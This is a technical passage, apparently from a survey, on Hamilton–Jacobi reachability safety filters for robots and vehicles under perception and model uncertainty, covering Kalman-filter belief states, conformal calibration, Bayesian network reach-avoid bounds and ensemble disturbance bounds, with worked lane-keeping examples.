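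This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality, and $H$ is the Hamiltonian. A solver starts from $l$ at time $T$ and works backwards. The control that attains the maximum can also serve as a safety filter, which lets the ordinary controller run while $V$ is well above zero and takes over when $V$ approaches zero.

With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. For larger systems, a method called DeepReach represents $V$ by a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times. (The disturbance bound can also come from an ensemble of learned dynamics models, and some filters compute $V$ in the latent space of a world model. Later sections cover both.)

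### A fixed controller with bounded perception error

Lin and colleagues call their framework RoVer-CoRe. It combines the observation $p$, the estimator $q$ and the controller $\pi$ into one closed-loop system whose only inputs are the disturbance $d$ and the perception error $e$:

$$\dot x = f(x,\, \pi(q(p(x),e)),\, d), \qquad H = \min_{d,\,e}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,\, \pi(q(p(x),e)),\, d)$$

The difficulty is computing the minimum over $e$, because $\pi$ may be a neural network.

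For simple controllers, the minimum has a formula. In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images. The turning rate is $\tan(a\hat p_x + b\hat\theta)$, with $a = -0.013$ and $b = -0.44$. The tangent rises with its argument, so the worst error in each estimate is always one end of its permitted interval, and the sign of the gradient determines which end. (The printed formula has a sine where the minimum requires the sign function. A sine would generally give errors smaller than the bound and could make the tube too small, so this is presumably a misprint.)

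Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from the network's errors on simulated runway images. With bounds that covered up to 99.68% of those errors, they could verify that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, but controllers with other values of $a$ and $b$ were safe. Each value function took at most two seconds to compute on a grid of about a million points.

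As in the section on certificates, the share of individual errors that fall within the bounds is not the probability of safety. At ten images per second, if errors were independent, only 53% of the 20-second runs would have every error within the bounds. The same bounds represent both aleatoric and epistemic errors, so the proof accounts for epistemic errors only where they appeared on the test images.

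For a complicated controller, one can compute a box $U(x)$ that contains every control the controller might choose in state $x$ under any permitted error, and use

$$H \ge \min_{d,\; u \in U(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

A lower Hamiltonian lowers $V$ and enlarges the tube, so the result remains sound. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. They tested two controllers, a table of precomputed actions and a neural network trained to imitate the table. Computing the boxes for the network took about 30 minutes, and solving for $V$ took 20 seconds. The network's tubes were larger, partly because it imitated the table imperfectly and partly because its boxes were loose.

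Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from every grid state for the table controller and still missed many unsafe states. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would not have helped much. Random errors rarely point in the harmful direction for as long as a persistent error can.

They also computed how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before it enters a region that would be unsafe even with the lights on. When the lights switched on just before that time, the rover avoided the collisions that the worst-case errors had caused.

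In a simplified rover problem, the set-based verification tool NNV 2.0 produced tubes with 1.86 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's after 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times after 2.5 seconds. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the wrapping effect, which a fixed grid avoids. The grid solution has discretisation error, however, so unlike the set-based result, it is not a strict over-approximation.

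### Making the uncertainty part of the state

RoVer-CoRe checks a given controller. Finding the best control when only an estimate is available requires including the estimate in the game. Paudel and Borquez do this for vehicles that use a Kalman filter or a related filter.

A Kalman filter maintains an estimate $\hat x$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the true state is likely to be from the estimate. When a measurement $y$ arrives, the filter subtracts the measurement it predicted, $h(\hat x)$. The difference $e = y - h(\hat x)$ is called the innovation, and the filter moves its estimate by a multiple of $e$. For a single quantity, the variance $\sigma^2$ changes as

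$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{dt} = q - \frac{\sigma^4}{r}$$

where $q$ is the strength of the random disturbances and $r$ that of the measurement noise. Disturbances increase the variance and measurements reduce it until it settles at $\sqrt{qr}$. The innovation does not appear in this equation, so once the path of the estimate is given, the solver can calculate the future covariance without knowing the future measurements.

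Paudel and Borquez apply HJ reachability to the belief state $z = (x, \hat x, \Sigma)$, where $x$ now stands for the variables that the vehicle knows exactly. The unknown measurements enter as an adversary that chooses each component of the innovation from an interval of $\kappa$ standard deviations on either side of zero:

$$|e_i| \le \kappa\sqrt{S_{ii}}, \qquad S = C\Sigma C^{\top} + R$$

Here $C$ describes how the measurement depends on the state, and $R$ is the covariance of the measurement noise. The failure set grows with the uncertainty of the position estimate $\hat p$:

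$$\ell(z) = l(x,\hat p) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}$$

$\Sigma_{pp}$ is the covariance of the position error, and the square root of its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. The rest of the computation is unchanged, except that $\ell$ replaces $l$ and the innovation is added to the disturbances.

Estimating two variables adds three covariance entries to the state and estimating three adds six, so a car with three state variables becomes a nine-dimensional problem. Paudel and Borquez therefore train DeepReach networks instead of using a grid.

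### The guarantee at each instant

Suppose that, given the current belief, the position error $\tilde p = p - \hat p$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_{pp}$. Then, by the theorem, whenever $V(z,t) > 0$, the true position $p$ is outside the failure set with probability at least $\Pr(\chi^2_n \le \kappa^2)$. Here $n$ is the number of position coordinates, and $\chi^2_n$ is the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables.

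The proof has three steps:

1. $V$ is the smallest value of $\ell$ along a trajectory that starts at $z$, so $V \le \ell(z)$. If $V$ is positive, then $l(x,\hat p) > \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}$, meaning that the estimate is more than $\kappa$ of the largest standard deviations from failure.
2. Rescale the error to $w = \Sigma_{pp}^{-1/2}\tilde p$, which has unit variance in every direction. If $\|w\| \le \kappa$, then $\|\tilde p\| \le \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}$. A distance changes by at most as much as the position does, so $l(x,p) \ge l(x,\hat p) - \|\tilde p\| > 0$ and the true position is safe.
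3. The probability that $\|w\| \le \kappa$ is $\Pr(\chi^2_n \le \kappa^2)$, because the components of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians.

In two dimensions this probability is $1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, which is 0.989 for $\kappa = 3$ and 0.865 for $\kappa = 2$. For $\kappa = 3$, it is 0.997 in one dimension and 0.971 in three.

The proof uses $V$ only in the first step, where $\ell(z) > 0$ would be enough. The value function matters afterward, when the controller uses it to keep $\ell$ positive as the estimate and covariance change. The probability guarantee still holds if the filter overestimates the covariance of a zero-mean Gaussian error, but not if it underestimates it.

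### Pursuit, quadrotor and car

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with four others in simulation. The first, the ordinary HJ filter, treats the estimate as the true state. Two variants of it add a constant margin of $\kappa$ standard deviations, one using the steady-state variance and the other a larger maximum variance. The fourth, from *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023), constrains the control at each moment so that the estimate stays a set number of standard deviations from the obstacle, without planning ahead for new measurements.

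In the pursuit experiment, an evader tries to stay at least 0.25 m from a pursuer that moves at the same speed and knows the true positions. The noise is deliberately large, with a steady-state standard deviation of 0.22 m in each direction. The table gives results for $\kappa = 3$, with 7,500 five-second runs for each combination of filter and initial variance.

| Filter | Collisions, initial variance 0.001 | Collisions, initial variance 0.05 | Runs in which the filter acted, initial variance 0.001 |
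|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 25.4% | – |
| Ordinary HJ | 30.4% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| HJ with steady-state margin | 10.7% | 7.1% | 76.8% |
| HJ with maximum margin | 7.2% | 4.1% | 85.5% |
| Belief control barrier function | 7.7% | 3.8% | 76.1% |
| Estimation-aware HJ | 2.5% | 0.1% | 100% |

Collisions are rarer with the larger initial variance even without a filter, probably because each run starts 0.3 m outside the estimation-aware tube, which is larger when the variance is larger, so the pursuer starts further away. The estimation-aware filter is the safest in both columns, but it is very cautious. In the plane of relative positions, its tube has on average 13.6 times the area of the ordinary tube at the smaller variance and 37 times at the larger. The filter acted in every run with the smaller variance, although more than two-thirds of those runs would have ended safely without it.

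In the other two experiments, a quadrotor flies past an obstacle in the worst-case wind, and a car drives past an obstacle while moving away from the beacon it uses to measure its position. The car's measurements get noisier with distance, and it never measures its heading. Each entry is the collision rate in 2,000 runs.

| Filter | Quadrotor, $\kappa = 2$ | Quadrotor, $\kappa = 3$ | Car, $\kappa = 3$ |
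|---|---|---|---|
| HJ with steady-state margin | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| HJ with maximum margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Belief control barrier function | 16.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware HJ | 1.55% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary HJ filter collided in 70.8% of the quadrotor runs and 61.3% of the car runs, because it acted too late.

A constant margin does surprisingly well for the quadrotor and the car. With the maximum margin, the quadrotor never collided, even at $\kappa = 2$. In those runs its average clearance from the obstacle was 0.52 m, close to the 0.49 m of the estimation-aware filter at $\kappa = 3$, which intervened 16% less. The quadrotor's covariance starts at the steady state and stays there, so this example does little to test a margin that adapts. The car's covariance does change, and there the estimation-aware filter intervened 36% less than the maximum margin. But the steady-state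 margin intervened even less, and its three collisions in 2,000 runs are too few to distinguish it from a filter with none. An engineer who can tune a margin in simulation may therefore gain little from the extra computation that the estimation-aware filter requires. The strongest reason to use that filter is its performance in the pursuit, where both constant margins failed much more often.

The networks that represent $V$ also make errors. In the pursuit problem, Paudel and Borquez could compute a grid solution for equal and uncorrelated position variances, but had none for unequal variances. In the equal-variance case, the learned tube marked between 3.9% and 8.5% of the grid tube as safe, with the largest share at the smallest variance.

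### A bias that the filter does not model

Because of its assumptions about the error, the theorem covers the measurement noise that the engineer modeled in the filter but not errors from what the perception network has failed to learn.

Suppose a Kalman filter tracks the lane car's offset from the known steering input and the network's measurements. Wind shifts the car at random with a standard deviation of 0.035 m per frame, and the network's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. In steady state, the filter moves its estimate by a ninth of each innovation, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With $\kappa = 3$, the enlarged failure set begins 0.6 m from the lane centre. Even if every innovation lies at the edge of its permitted interval, steering with a gain of 0.2 keeps the estimate within 0.53 m of the centre. The centre is therefore certified, and the theorem gives a probability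 of at least 99.7% that the car is in its lane.

Now the car reaches the roadworks, and the network tracks the wrong line, so that every measurement is 1.2 m too far to the right. The mean error of the estimate follows

$$\text{new error} = \tfrac{8}{9} \times \text{old error} + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.2$$

and settles at 1.2 m. The steering brings the estimate to zero and so puts the car 1.2 m to the left of the centre, 0.3 m beyond the edge. The probability that the car is in its lane is now about 0.1%, but the certificate still gives at least 99.7%.

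The innovations barely reveal the bias, because once the estimate has absorbed it, the predicted and actual measurements are both 1.2 m too far to the right and the bias cancels in their difference. If the bias appears suddenly, the mean innovation exceeds the limit of 0.95 m in the first two frames, then falls to 0.11 m after 20 frames that look roughly ordinary. If the bias builds up slowly, the innovations may never leave the permitted range. Adding the bias to the filter's state does not help a car with only this camera, because each measurement contains only the sum of offset and bias.

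Feeding an ensemble's total variance into the filter as measurement noise repeats the mistake of adding the two variances. If the ensemble correctly indicates a possible bias of 0.3 m, adding $0.3^2$ to the noise variance raises the standard deviation of the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.12 m. The margin then grows by 0.06 m instead of the 0.3 m needed to cover the bias. A sound alternative, if a bound on the bias is available, is to subtract that bound from $\ell$ directly. The proof then works as before, and the certified estimates lie within 0.3 m of the centre instead of 0.6 m.

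A filter can also be overconfident without a faulty network. *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) calls an estimator inconsistent if it underestimates the uncertainty of its estimates, and describes how this happens when a robot maps its surroundings and locates itself at the same time. An extended Kalman filter linearizes the system's equations around its current estimate, and the linearized equations can imply that the measurements contain information about directions in which the real system cannot be observed. In a tracking example from *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026), the squared innovations of another kind of Kalman filter, divided by their predicted variance, regularly exceeded 5.99 even under nominal conditions, a level that a consistent filter exceeds in only one measurement in 20. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* also says that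 its Gaussian belief is only approximate for nonlinear systems, and leaves the mismatch to future work.

### From one instant to a whole run

At $\kappa = 3$, the theorem allows a failure probability of 1.1% at each instant, but 2.5% of the pursuit runs with the smallest initial variance ended in a collision. This does not contradict the theorem, because the probability of failing at some point during a run can be higher than the probability of failing at any given instant. Errors in the learned value function may also have contributed.

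Real innovations can also leave the permitted box. With two measured coordinates and $\kappa = 3$, a Gaussian innovation with covariance $S$ falls outside it 0.54% of the time, and the probability that 100 independent innovations all stay inside is 58%. A single excursion usually does little harm because the adversary in the game is allowed to push in the same direction throughout, whereas real innovations partly cancel.

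Over short intervals, though, there is less cancellation. In the pursuit experiment at steady state, the box lets the adversary move the estimate by 0.95 m per second in each coordinate. The filter models measurement noise as continuous white noise, so the corrections over $T$ seconds have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05\,T}$ metres. The box therefore covers 4.2 standard deviations over one second but only 1.3 over a tenth of a second. A belief just outside the tube can jump into it even if every assumption about the noise is correct. The theorem then no longer applies, although the vehicle can detect this from the value of $V$. The tubes also cover only one second, while the simulated runs last five to eight seconds.

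Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend control barrier functions from single instants to a time horizon. They represent the belief by sampled states (particles) and record the smallest safety margin each particle reaches between two measurements. Conformal prediction determines how many particles the controller has to keep safe. If the probability of failure between measurements is at most $\bar\delta$, the system stays safe over $M$ such intervals with probability at least $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. This bound also requires that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

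For a total failure probability of $\delta$, the correct formula is $\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$, but the paper prints $1-\delta^{1/M}$. With $\delta$ = 1% and $M$ = 100 intervals, the printed formula gives a $\bar\delta$ of 4.5%, which guarantees safety with a probability of 1% instead of 99%. The correct value is about 0.01%, for which conformal prediction needs nearly 10,000 particles. More importantly, the particles come from the filter's own belief. Conformal prediction here corrects for the finite number of particles, not for errors in that belief, so the unmodelled bias would invalidate this guarantee too.

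Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, instead calibrate on true estimation errors. They use the largest error in each recorded run to compute a conformal bound $r$, as in the section on calibration, and then replace the distance to failure by its smallest value within a radius $r$ of the estimate:

$$\ell_\alpha(\hat x) = \min_{\|\varepsilon\| \le r}\; l(\hat x + \varepsilon)$$

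The full method also lets $r$ grow slightly between samples and bounds how far the errors can push the estimate. With these changes, it solves an HJ equation for the estimate and uses the result as a safety filter. If the filter keeps $\ell_\alpha$ at or above zero and the error stays within the bound, the true state is safe throughout. A new run from the same conditions therefore stays safe for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is the trajectory guarantee that Paudel and Borquez leave open. It does not need a Gaussian error, but it requires valid bounds on how the estimator responds to errors, and calibration runs with the same controller and filter and with any bias the guarantee is meant to cover.

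Jahanshahi and Chen's example is a vehicle in the plane that measures only its position and steers between obstacles for five seconds. With 500 calibration runs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the error bound was 0.0742, and they report that safety exceeded 95% in simulation. The calibration runs used disturbances drawn from a uniform distribution, apparently anew at each step, but the stated limits also allow a constant push of 0.1. Their estimator never corrects its speed estimate from the measurements, so such a push would cause a speed error of 0.5 and a position error of 0.22 after five seconds. The combined error of 0.55 is more than seven times the calibrated bound. The 95% therefore applies to disturbances like those in the calibration runs, not every disturbance within the limits.

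### Uncertainty about another road user

The beliefs so far concerned the vehicle's own state or relative position, but a belief can also describe what the vehicle does not know about someone else. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s along one axis, or a Segway rider, who moves at up to 8 m/s, and has nine possible destinations. This uncertainty is epistemic, and watching the person reduces it.

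In the HJ game, a belief-space safety filter guards only against movements that fit a sufficiently probable hypothesis, here a type of person with at least 20% probability. Once the car has ruled out a Segway rider, it no longer has to allow for speeds of 8 m/s. Because the game includes belief updates, the filter can account for what the car will learn by waiting. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter without beliefs, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The opponent had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's belief split almost evenly between the hypotheses.

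Earlier work proved that such a filter is safe if it uses the exact value function and the person's movement always lies within the range the car has inferred. Hu drops both assumptions and tests the complete system on sampled starting states. If $k$ of $N$ simulated runs fail, the binomial formula from the section on calibration gives an upper limit on the failure probability of a whole run. Of 20,000 runs, 438 failed, which certifies with 99.999% confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 97.34%.

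Most of these failures came from wrong inference. The inferred range missed the person's movement in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, only 100 (0.5%) were unsafe. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would work, and certified the filter only for starting states where it predicted success. In 20,000 new runs from those states, only 107 failed, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. Inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

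The two levels apply to different starting states, because the classifier rejected 4.67% of states in a separate test. In a rejected state, the car has to hand control to a human or use a more conservative filter. Hu also found that without the classifier, the engineer had to shrink the safe set everywhere to reach the same certified safety level, and the car then rejected considerably more starting states.

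Both certificates hold for one fixed opponent and one distribution of starting states. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than the trained opponent, which is plausible but unproven. The method also assumes that the filter's interventions do not change the distribution of trajectories, but a real pedestrian may well react to a car that brakes early. Hu suggests relaxing this assumption with conformal methods for interacting agents.

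## Carrying ignorance about the model itself

When the lane car's filter absorbed a bias of 1.2 m, the certificate stayed at 99.7% because the analysis contained only one description of the sensor. An analysis that also included networks that track the wrong line could have counted their failures. Several methods do this by replacing a single learned model with a set of models, or a probability distribution over models, and propagating that set or distribution through the reachability computation.

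Researchers developed these methods mainly for learned dynamics, where a network predicts the next state from the current state and the control. Not all of the methods' techniques apply to camera-based perception, because a dynamics network has only a handful of inputs and a perception network takes in thousands of pixels.

### Weights known only to within intervals

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function $\Phi$. With one input $z$, its output is $y = \Phi(wz + b)$. Verification tools normally treat $w$ and $b$ as exact and let only $z$ vary. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) lets all three vary within intervals, so the result covers every network whose weights and biases lie in those intervals.

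Suppose the input $z$ lies between 1 and 2, the weight $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bias $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The product $wz$ then lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and adding $b$ gives a range from 0.3 to 1.3. If the weight were exactly 0.5 and the bias exactly 0, the range would be 0.5 to 1.0, so uncertainty about the weight and bias doubles its width. An increasing activation function then maps the ends of this range to the ends of the output range.

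This arithmetic is exact for one neuron but becomes loose over several layers, because it does not track which neurons share an input. Meyer's main algorithm therefore uses bounds on the derivative of the output with respect to each uncertain quantity. If the output can only rise with a quantity, the output is lowest at the lower end of that quantity's interval. If the sign of the derivative is unknown, the algorithm picks the more likely direction and widens the result to allow for the other.

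For example, let $w$ lie between −0.1 and 0.3, with $b = 0$ and no activation function. The derivative with respect to $z$ is $w$, whose interval is mostly positive. The neuron's output is −0.1 when $w$ and $z$ are both at their lower ends and 0.6 when both are at their upper ends. Since the interval for $z$ has width 1 and the derivative can be as low as −0.1, the algorithm widens the result by 0.1 on each side, to −0.2 and 0.7. The true range is −0.2 to 0.6. For each layer, the algorithm repeats this calculation for every block of consecutive layers ending at that layer. Each result contains the true output, so the algorithm can intersect them.

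Meyer also extended an existing symbolic method that often gives better results when only the inputs are uncertain. When the weights were uncertain too, the derivative method was more precise and used less time and memory. He proposed the analysis as a step towards safe training and the repair of unsafe networks, and took the intervals as given. Choosing the intervals is the hard part for an engineer who wants to represent epistemic uncertainty, because training produces a single value for each weight.

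### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Training turns an initial distribution into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network to model a robot's dynamics and computes a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches a goal without hitting anything. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends this work. The next state is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, so the posterior represents the epistemic uncertainty and the noise the aleatoric.

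Let $G$ be the goal, $S$ the safe region outside it, and $V_k(x)$ the probability of reaching $G$ from $x$ within $k$ steps without leaving $S$ first. Then $V_k$ is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. $V_0$ is also 0 in $S$, and for $x$ in $S$,

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \int V_k(x')\, p(x' \mid x, u, D)\, dx'$$

Here $u$ is the control in state $x$, and $p$ is the distribution of the next state, averaged over the noise and over the posterior given the data $D$. The integral has no closed form, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$, working backwards from the goal:

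1. Choose a threshold $v$, for example the highest bound among neighbouring cells at the previous stage of the computation.
2. Draw weights from the posterior and widen each draw into a box by adding a small margin to every weight.
3. Propagate the entire cell, the possible controls and the box through the network with interval bounds, and add noise of up to $\epsilon$ in each coordinate.
4. Accept the box if every cell that the result touches has a bound of at least $v$.
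5. Compute the posterior probability of the accepted boxes together, counting overlaps once.

If $H$ is the union of the accepted boxes, $n$ the number of state variables and $\eta$ the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays within $\epsilon$, the new bound is

$$K_{k+1}(q) = v\,\eta^n \int_H p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

With $v$ = 0.95, accepted boxes that contain 90% of the posterior, four state variables and $\eta$ = 0.99, the bound is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.82. Everything outside the accepted boxes counts as failure, as does any noise beyond $\epsilon$. The factor of 0.96 applies again at each step, so a state that needs 50 steps to reach the goal cannot have a bound above 13%. Raising $\eta$ to 0.9999 would lift that limit to 98%, but step 3 would then have to allow for noise of 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2.6.

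The 2023 experiments used a simulated point mass that moves in a plane around obstacles. Its state is two positions and two velocities. The network had one layer of 50 neurons, and certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores. The table compares a controller trained in the usual way with one chosen to maximise the lower bound.

| Layout | Controller | Successful simulated runs | Average lower bound over all states | States with a bound above zero |
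|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | ordinary | 79% | 21% | 64% |
| One obstacle | chosen for the bound | 94% | 79% | 81% |
| Three obstacles | ordinary | 81% | 19% | 48% |
| Three obstacles | chosen for the bound | 94% | 60% | 62% |
| Zigzag | ordinary | 82% | 19% | 19% |
| Zigzag | chosen for the bound | 100% | 71% | 91% |

Part of the gap between the simulation results and the bounds may arise because the bounds are averages over all states. The 2021 paper compared the two from the same starting states, all close to the goal. For a point mass with an ordinary controller, the average bound was 44% and the simulated success rate was 74%. After Wicker and colleagues trained the controller to raise the bound, they were 96% and 99%. These experiments simulated the robot with the Bayesian network, so they test how tight the bound is, but not whether the network describes a real robot correctly.

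Deeper networks gave looser bounds. With 12 neurons per layer, the average fell from 81% for one layer to 76% for two and 62% for three. Drawing more samples raised the three-layer figure to 87% and took 1.5 times as long. Much of the loss therefore came from posterior probability that the boxes had missed.

### A worse posterior can give a better certificate

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a neural network's weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates it with a sequence of sampled weights, whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the sequence grows. Variational inference fits a Gaussian to it, which is faster but tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

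Wicker and colleagues compared the Gaussian fit with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the layout with one obstacle. The Gaussian fit showed five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty. With the ordinary controller, its average lower bound was 40%, compared with 21% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although both networks had learned the same task. Choosing the method with the higher certified probability would therefore have meant choosing the one that understates the uncertainty. With controllers chosen for the bound, the difference almost disappeared (76% and 79%).

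The theorem is correct in both cases because it bounds a probability under whichever posterior the engineer supplies. It takes that posterior as given and does not test how well it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

### One network for the whole run, or a new one at each step

Wicker and colleagues note in a remark that averaging over the posterior at each step means their model draws new weights every time, instead of keeping one set fixed along a trajectory. They describe this as common in the literature, and it makes the recursion possible because the next state then depends only on the current one. But a real vehicle's network has one set of weights, so whatever it has failed to learn stays the same from frame to frame.

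Suppose 90% of the posterior for the lane car's perception network consists of networks that read the road correctly, and the other 10% track the wrong line, with an error of 1.2 m. With a gain of 0.4, a car starting at the centre leaves its lane after three wrong frames in a row, and some longer sequences with a correct frame in between have the same effect. Working out the chances for both models gives

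| Frames | Failure probability, one network throughout | Failure probability, new network in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | about 2% |
| 100 | 10% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 65% |

Redrawing the weights makes the car look safer over short runs, because correct frames interrupt the wrong ones, and more dangerous over long runs, because an unlucky sequence eventually occurs. So the lower bound from the recursion is valid for the model with redrawn weights but may be too high for a network whose weights stay fixed. Treating the fixed bias in the earlier lane example as independent noise was the same mistake, and it produced a bound of 0.42 m instead of 0.6 m.

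The 10% is also not a failure rate for any one car, which has either a correct network or a wrong one.

The recursion can be repaired by running it separately for each weight box. Choose disjoint boxes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ once for the entire computation, and let $K^{i}(x)$ be a lower bound on the probability of success that holds for all weights in $H_i$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success from } x) \;\ge\; \sum_i \Pr(H_i \mid D)\, K^{i}(x)$$

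The weights may still vary from step to step within a box, but the bound remains valid because the analysis here assumes the worst weights in the box instead of averaging over them. It needs about as many propagations through the network as the original algorithm, which also tests many boxes in every cell. The boxes are harder to choose, because each one now has to give good results along the whole route.

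If a single network can be verified in the loop, a simpler option is to draw complete networks from the posterior and verify each one. If 59 independent draws all pass, the binomial formula from the section on calibration gives 95% confidence that a network drawn from the posterior passes with probability at least 95%. This too depends on the quality of the posterior.

### Ensemble disagreement as a disturbance

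Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, avoid probabilities over weights altogether. They train an ensemble of five networks on a system's dynamics and let an adversary exploit the disagreement between them in a Hamilton–Jacobi game. Each network predicts the rate of change of the state as $f_1(x) + f_2(x)u$, where $u$ is the control. The ensemble mean serves as the model, and the Hamiltonian is

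$$H = \max_u \min_{d_1, d_2}\; \nabla V \cdot \big( f_1(x) + d_1 + (f_2(x) + d_2)\,u \big)$$

The adversary can choose each component of $d_1$ from $\pm\alpha$ times the standard deviation of the corresponding predictions of $f_1$, and each component of $d_2$ from $\pm\gamma$ times that of $f_2$. Wang and colleagues set both multipliers to 3 in all their experiments.

Because $d_2$ multiplies the control, a strong action also gives the adversary more influence. Suppose the gradient is 1, $u$ lies between −1 and 1, and $f_2$ has a mean prediction of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation is multiplied by 3 to set the bounds, the true effect of the control lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so full control raises the safety margin even in the worst case. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the range is −0.1 to 1.1. The control might now lower the margin, and the safest choice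 is $u = 0$. A multiplier of 2 would narrow the range to 0.1 to 0.9, and full control would again be best. The multiplier therefore affects how the vehicle drives as well as the size of its certified region.

In the first experiment, a pendulum had to stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed safe set lay entirely inside the true one, whereas the set computed from the ensemble mean alone included unsafe states. A conformal bound with 5,000 calibration samples and 95% coverage left no safe set, because a single bound for all states had to allow for the worst regions. Scaling the conformal scores by the ensemble's standard deviation (see the section on calibration) would have let the bound vary with the state.

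The second experiment used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to stay inside a rectangle while carrying a load. It stayed inside on both runs with the ensemble bound and left it on both runs with the controller based on the mean. This is encouraging, but two runs of each kind give little evidence of how often the bound fails.

The proof requires the true model error to lie within the bound in every state. Nothing in the method ensures this, and Wang and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty heuristic. A multiplier of 3 guarantees that all five predictions lie inside the bound, since none of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, but it doesn't guarantee that the true value does. Even if the true value behaved like a sixth prediction drawn independently from the same Gaussian, it would lie inside only about 93% of the time for a single output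 in a single state, compared with the 99.7% usually associated with three standard deviations. Raising the multiplier makes the true value more likely to lie inside the bound but shrinks the safe set, and the multiplier alone doesn't determine how likely that is.

A multiplier also helps little when all members share an error. The five networks agreed on about 20.1 m when the car ahead was 15 m away, so the multiplier would have to be about 22 to cover the true distance.

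One advantage of the method over redrawing weights from a posterior is that it covers a persistent error inside the bound, because the adversary may keep the error constant as well as change it from moment to moment. The method does not model aleatoric uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are deterministic.

### A model set that shrinks and noise that does not

The probabilistic zonotopes of Modares and colleagues, published in July 2026, represent both kinds of uncertainty together. A probabilistic zonotope has the form

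$$z = c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i + \sum_j \nu_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_i \in [-1,1], \quad \nu_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $c$, $g_i$ and $h_j$ are fixed vectors. The lane car's error with a bias of up to 0.3 m and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m has this form, with $c = 0$, $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.3$.

Modares and colleagues study linear systems $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$. They distinguish the disturbances that occurred during data collection from future ones. The past disturbances are unknown but fixed, and each possible sequence of them implies a particular $A$ and $B$. Ruling out sequences that contradict prior knowledge, or that no constant $A$ and $B$ could explain, therefore shrinks the set of possible models. Future disturbances remain random however much data the engineer collects.

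A one-variable system without control shows the difference. Let $x_{next} = ax + w$ with $a = 0.8$ and $|w| \le 0.1$, and suppose the engineer knows the limit on $w$ but not $a$. If the state goes from 1 to 0.75, $a$ must lie between 0.65 and 0.85. If it later goes from 2 to 1.56, $a$ must lie between 0.73 and 0.83. The largest state the system can eventually reach from zero is $0.1/(1-a)$, so the engineer can bound it by 0.67 after the first observation and 0.59 after the second. The bound cannot fall below 0.5, because the disturbance can push the system that far even when $a$ is known exactly.

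The main simulation has two state variables and covers four steps, with $\delta$ = 0.1% for the model set and for each disturbance.

| Method | Area of the final reachable set | Reduction from the unrefined set |
|---|---|---|
| Data without refinement | 255.5 | – |
| Earlier set-based method by Alanwar and colleagues | 221.4 | 13% |
| Earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, with a worst-case noise bound | 151.6 | 41% |
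| Modares and colleagues | 115.2 | 55% |
| True $A$ and $B$ known | 15.6 | 94% |

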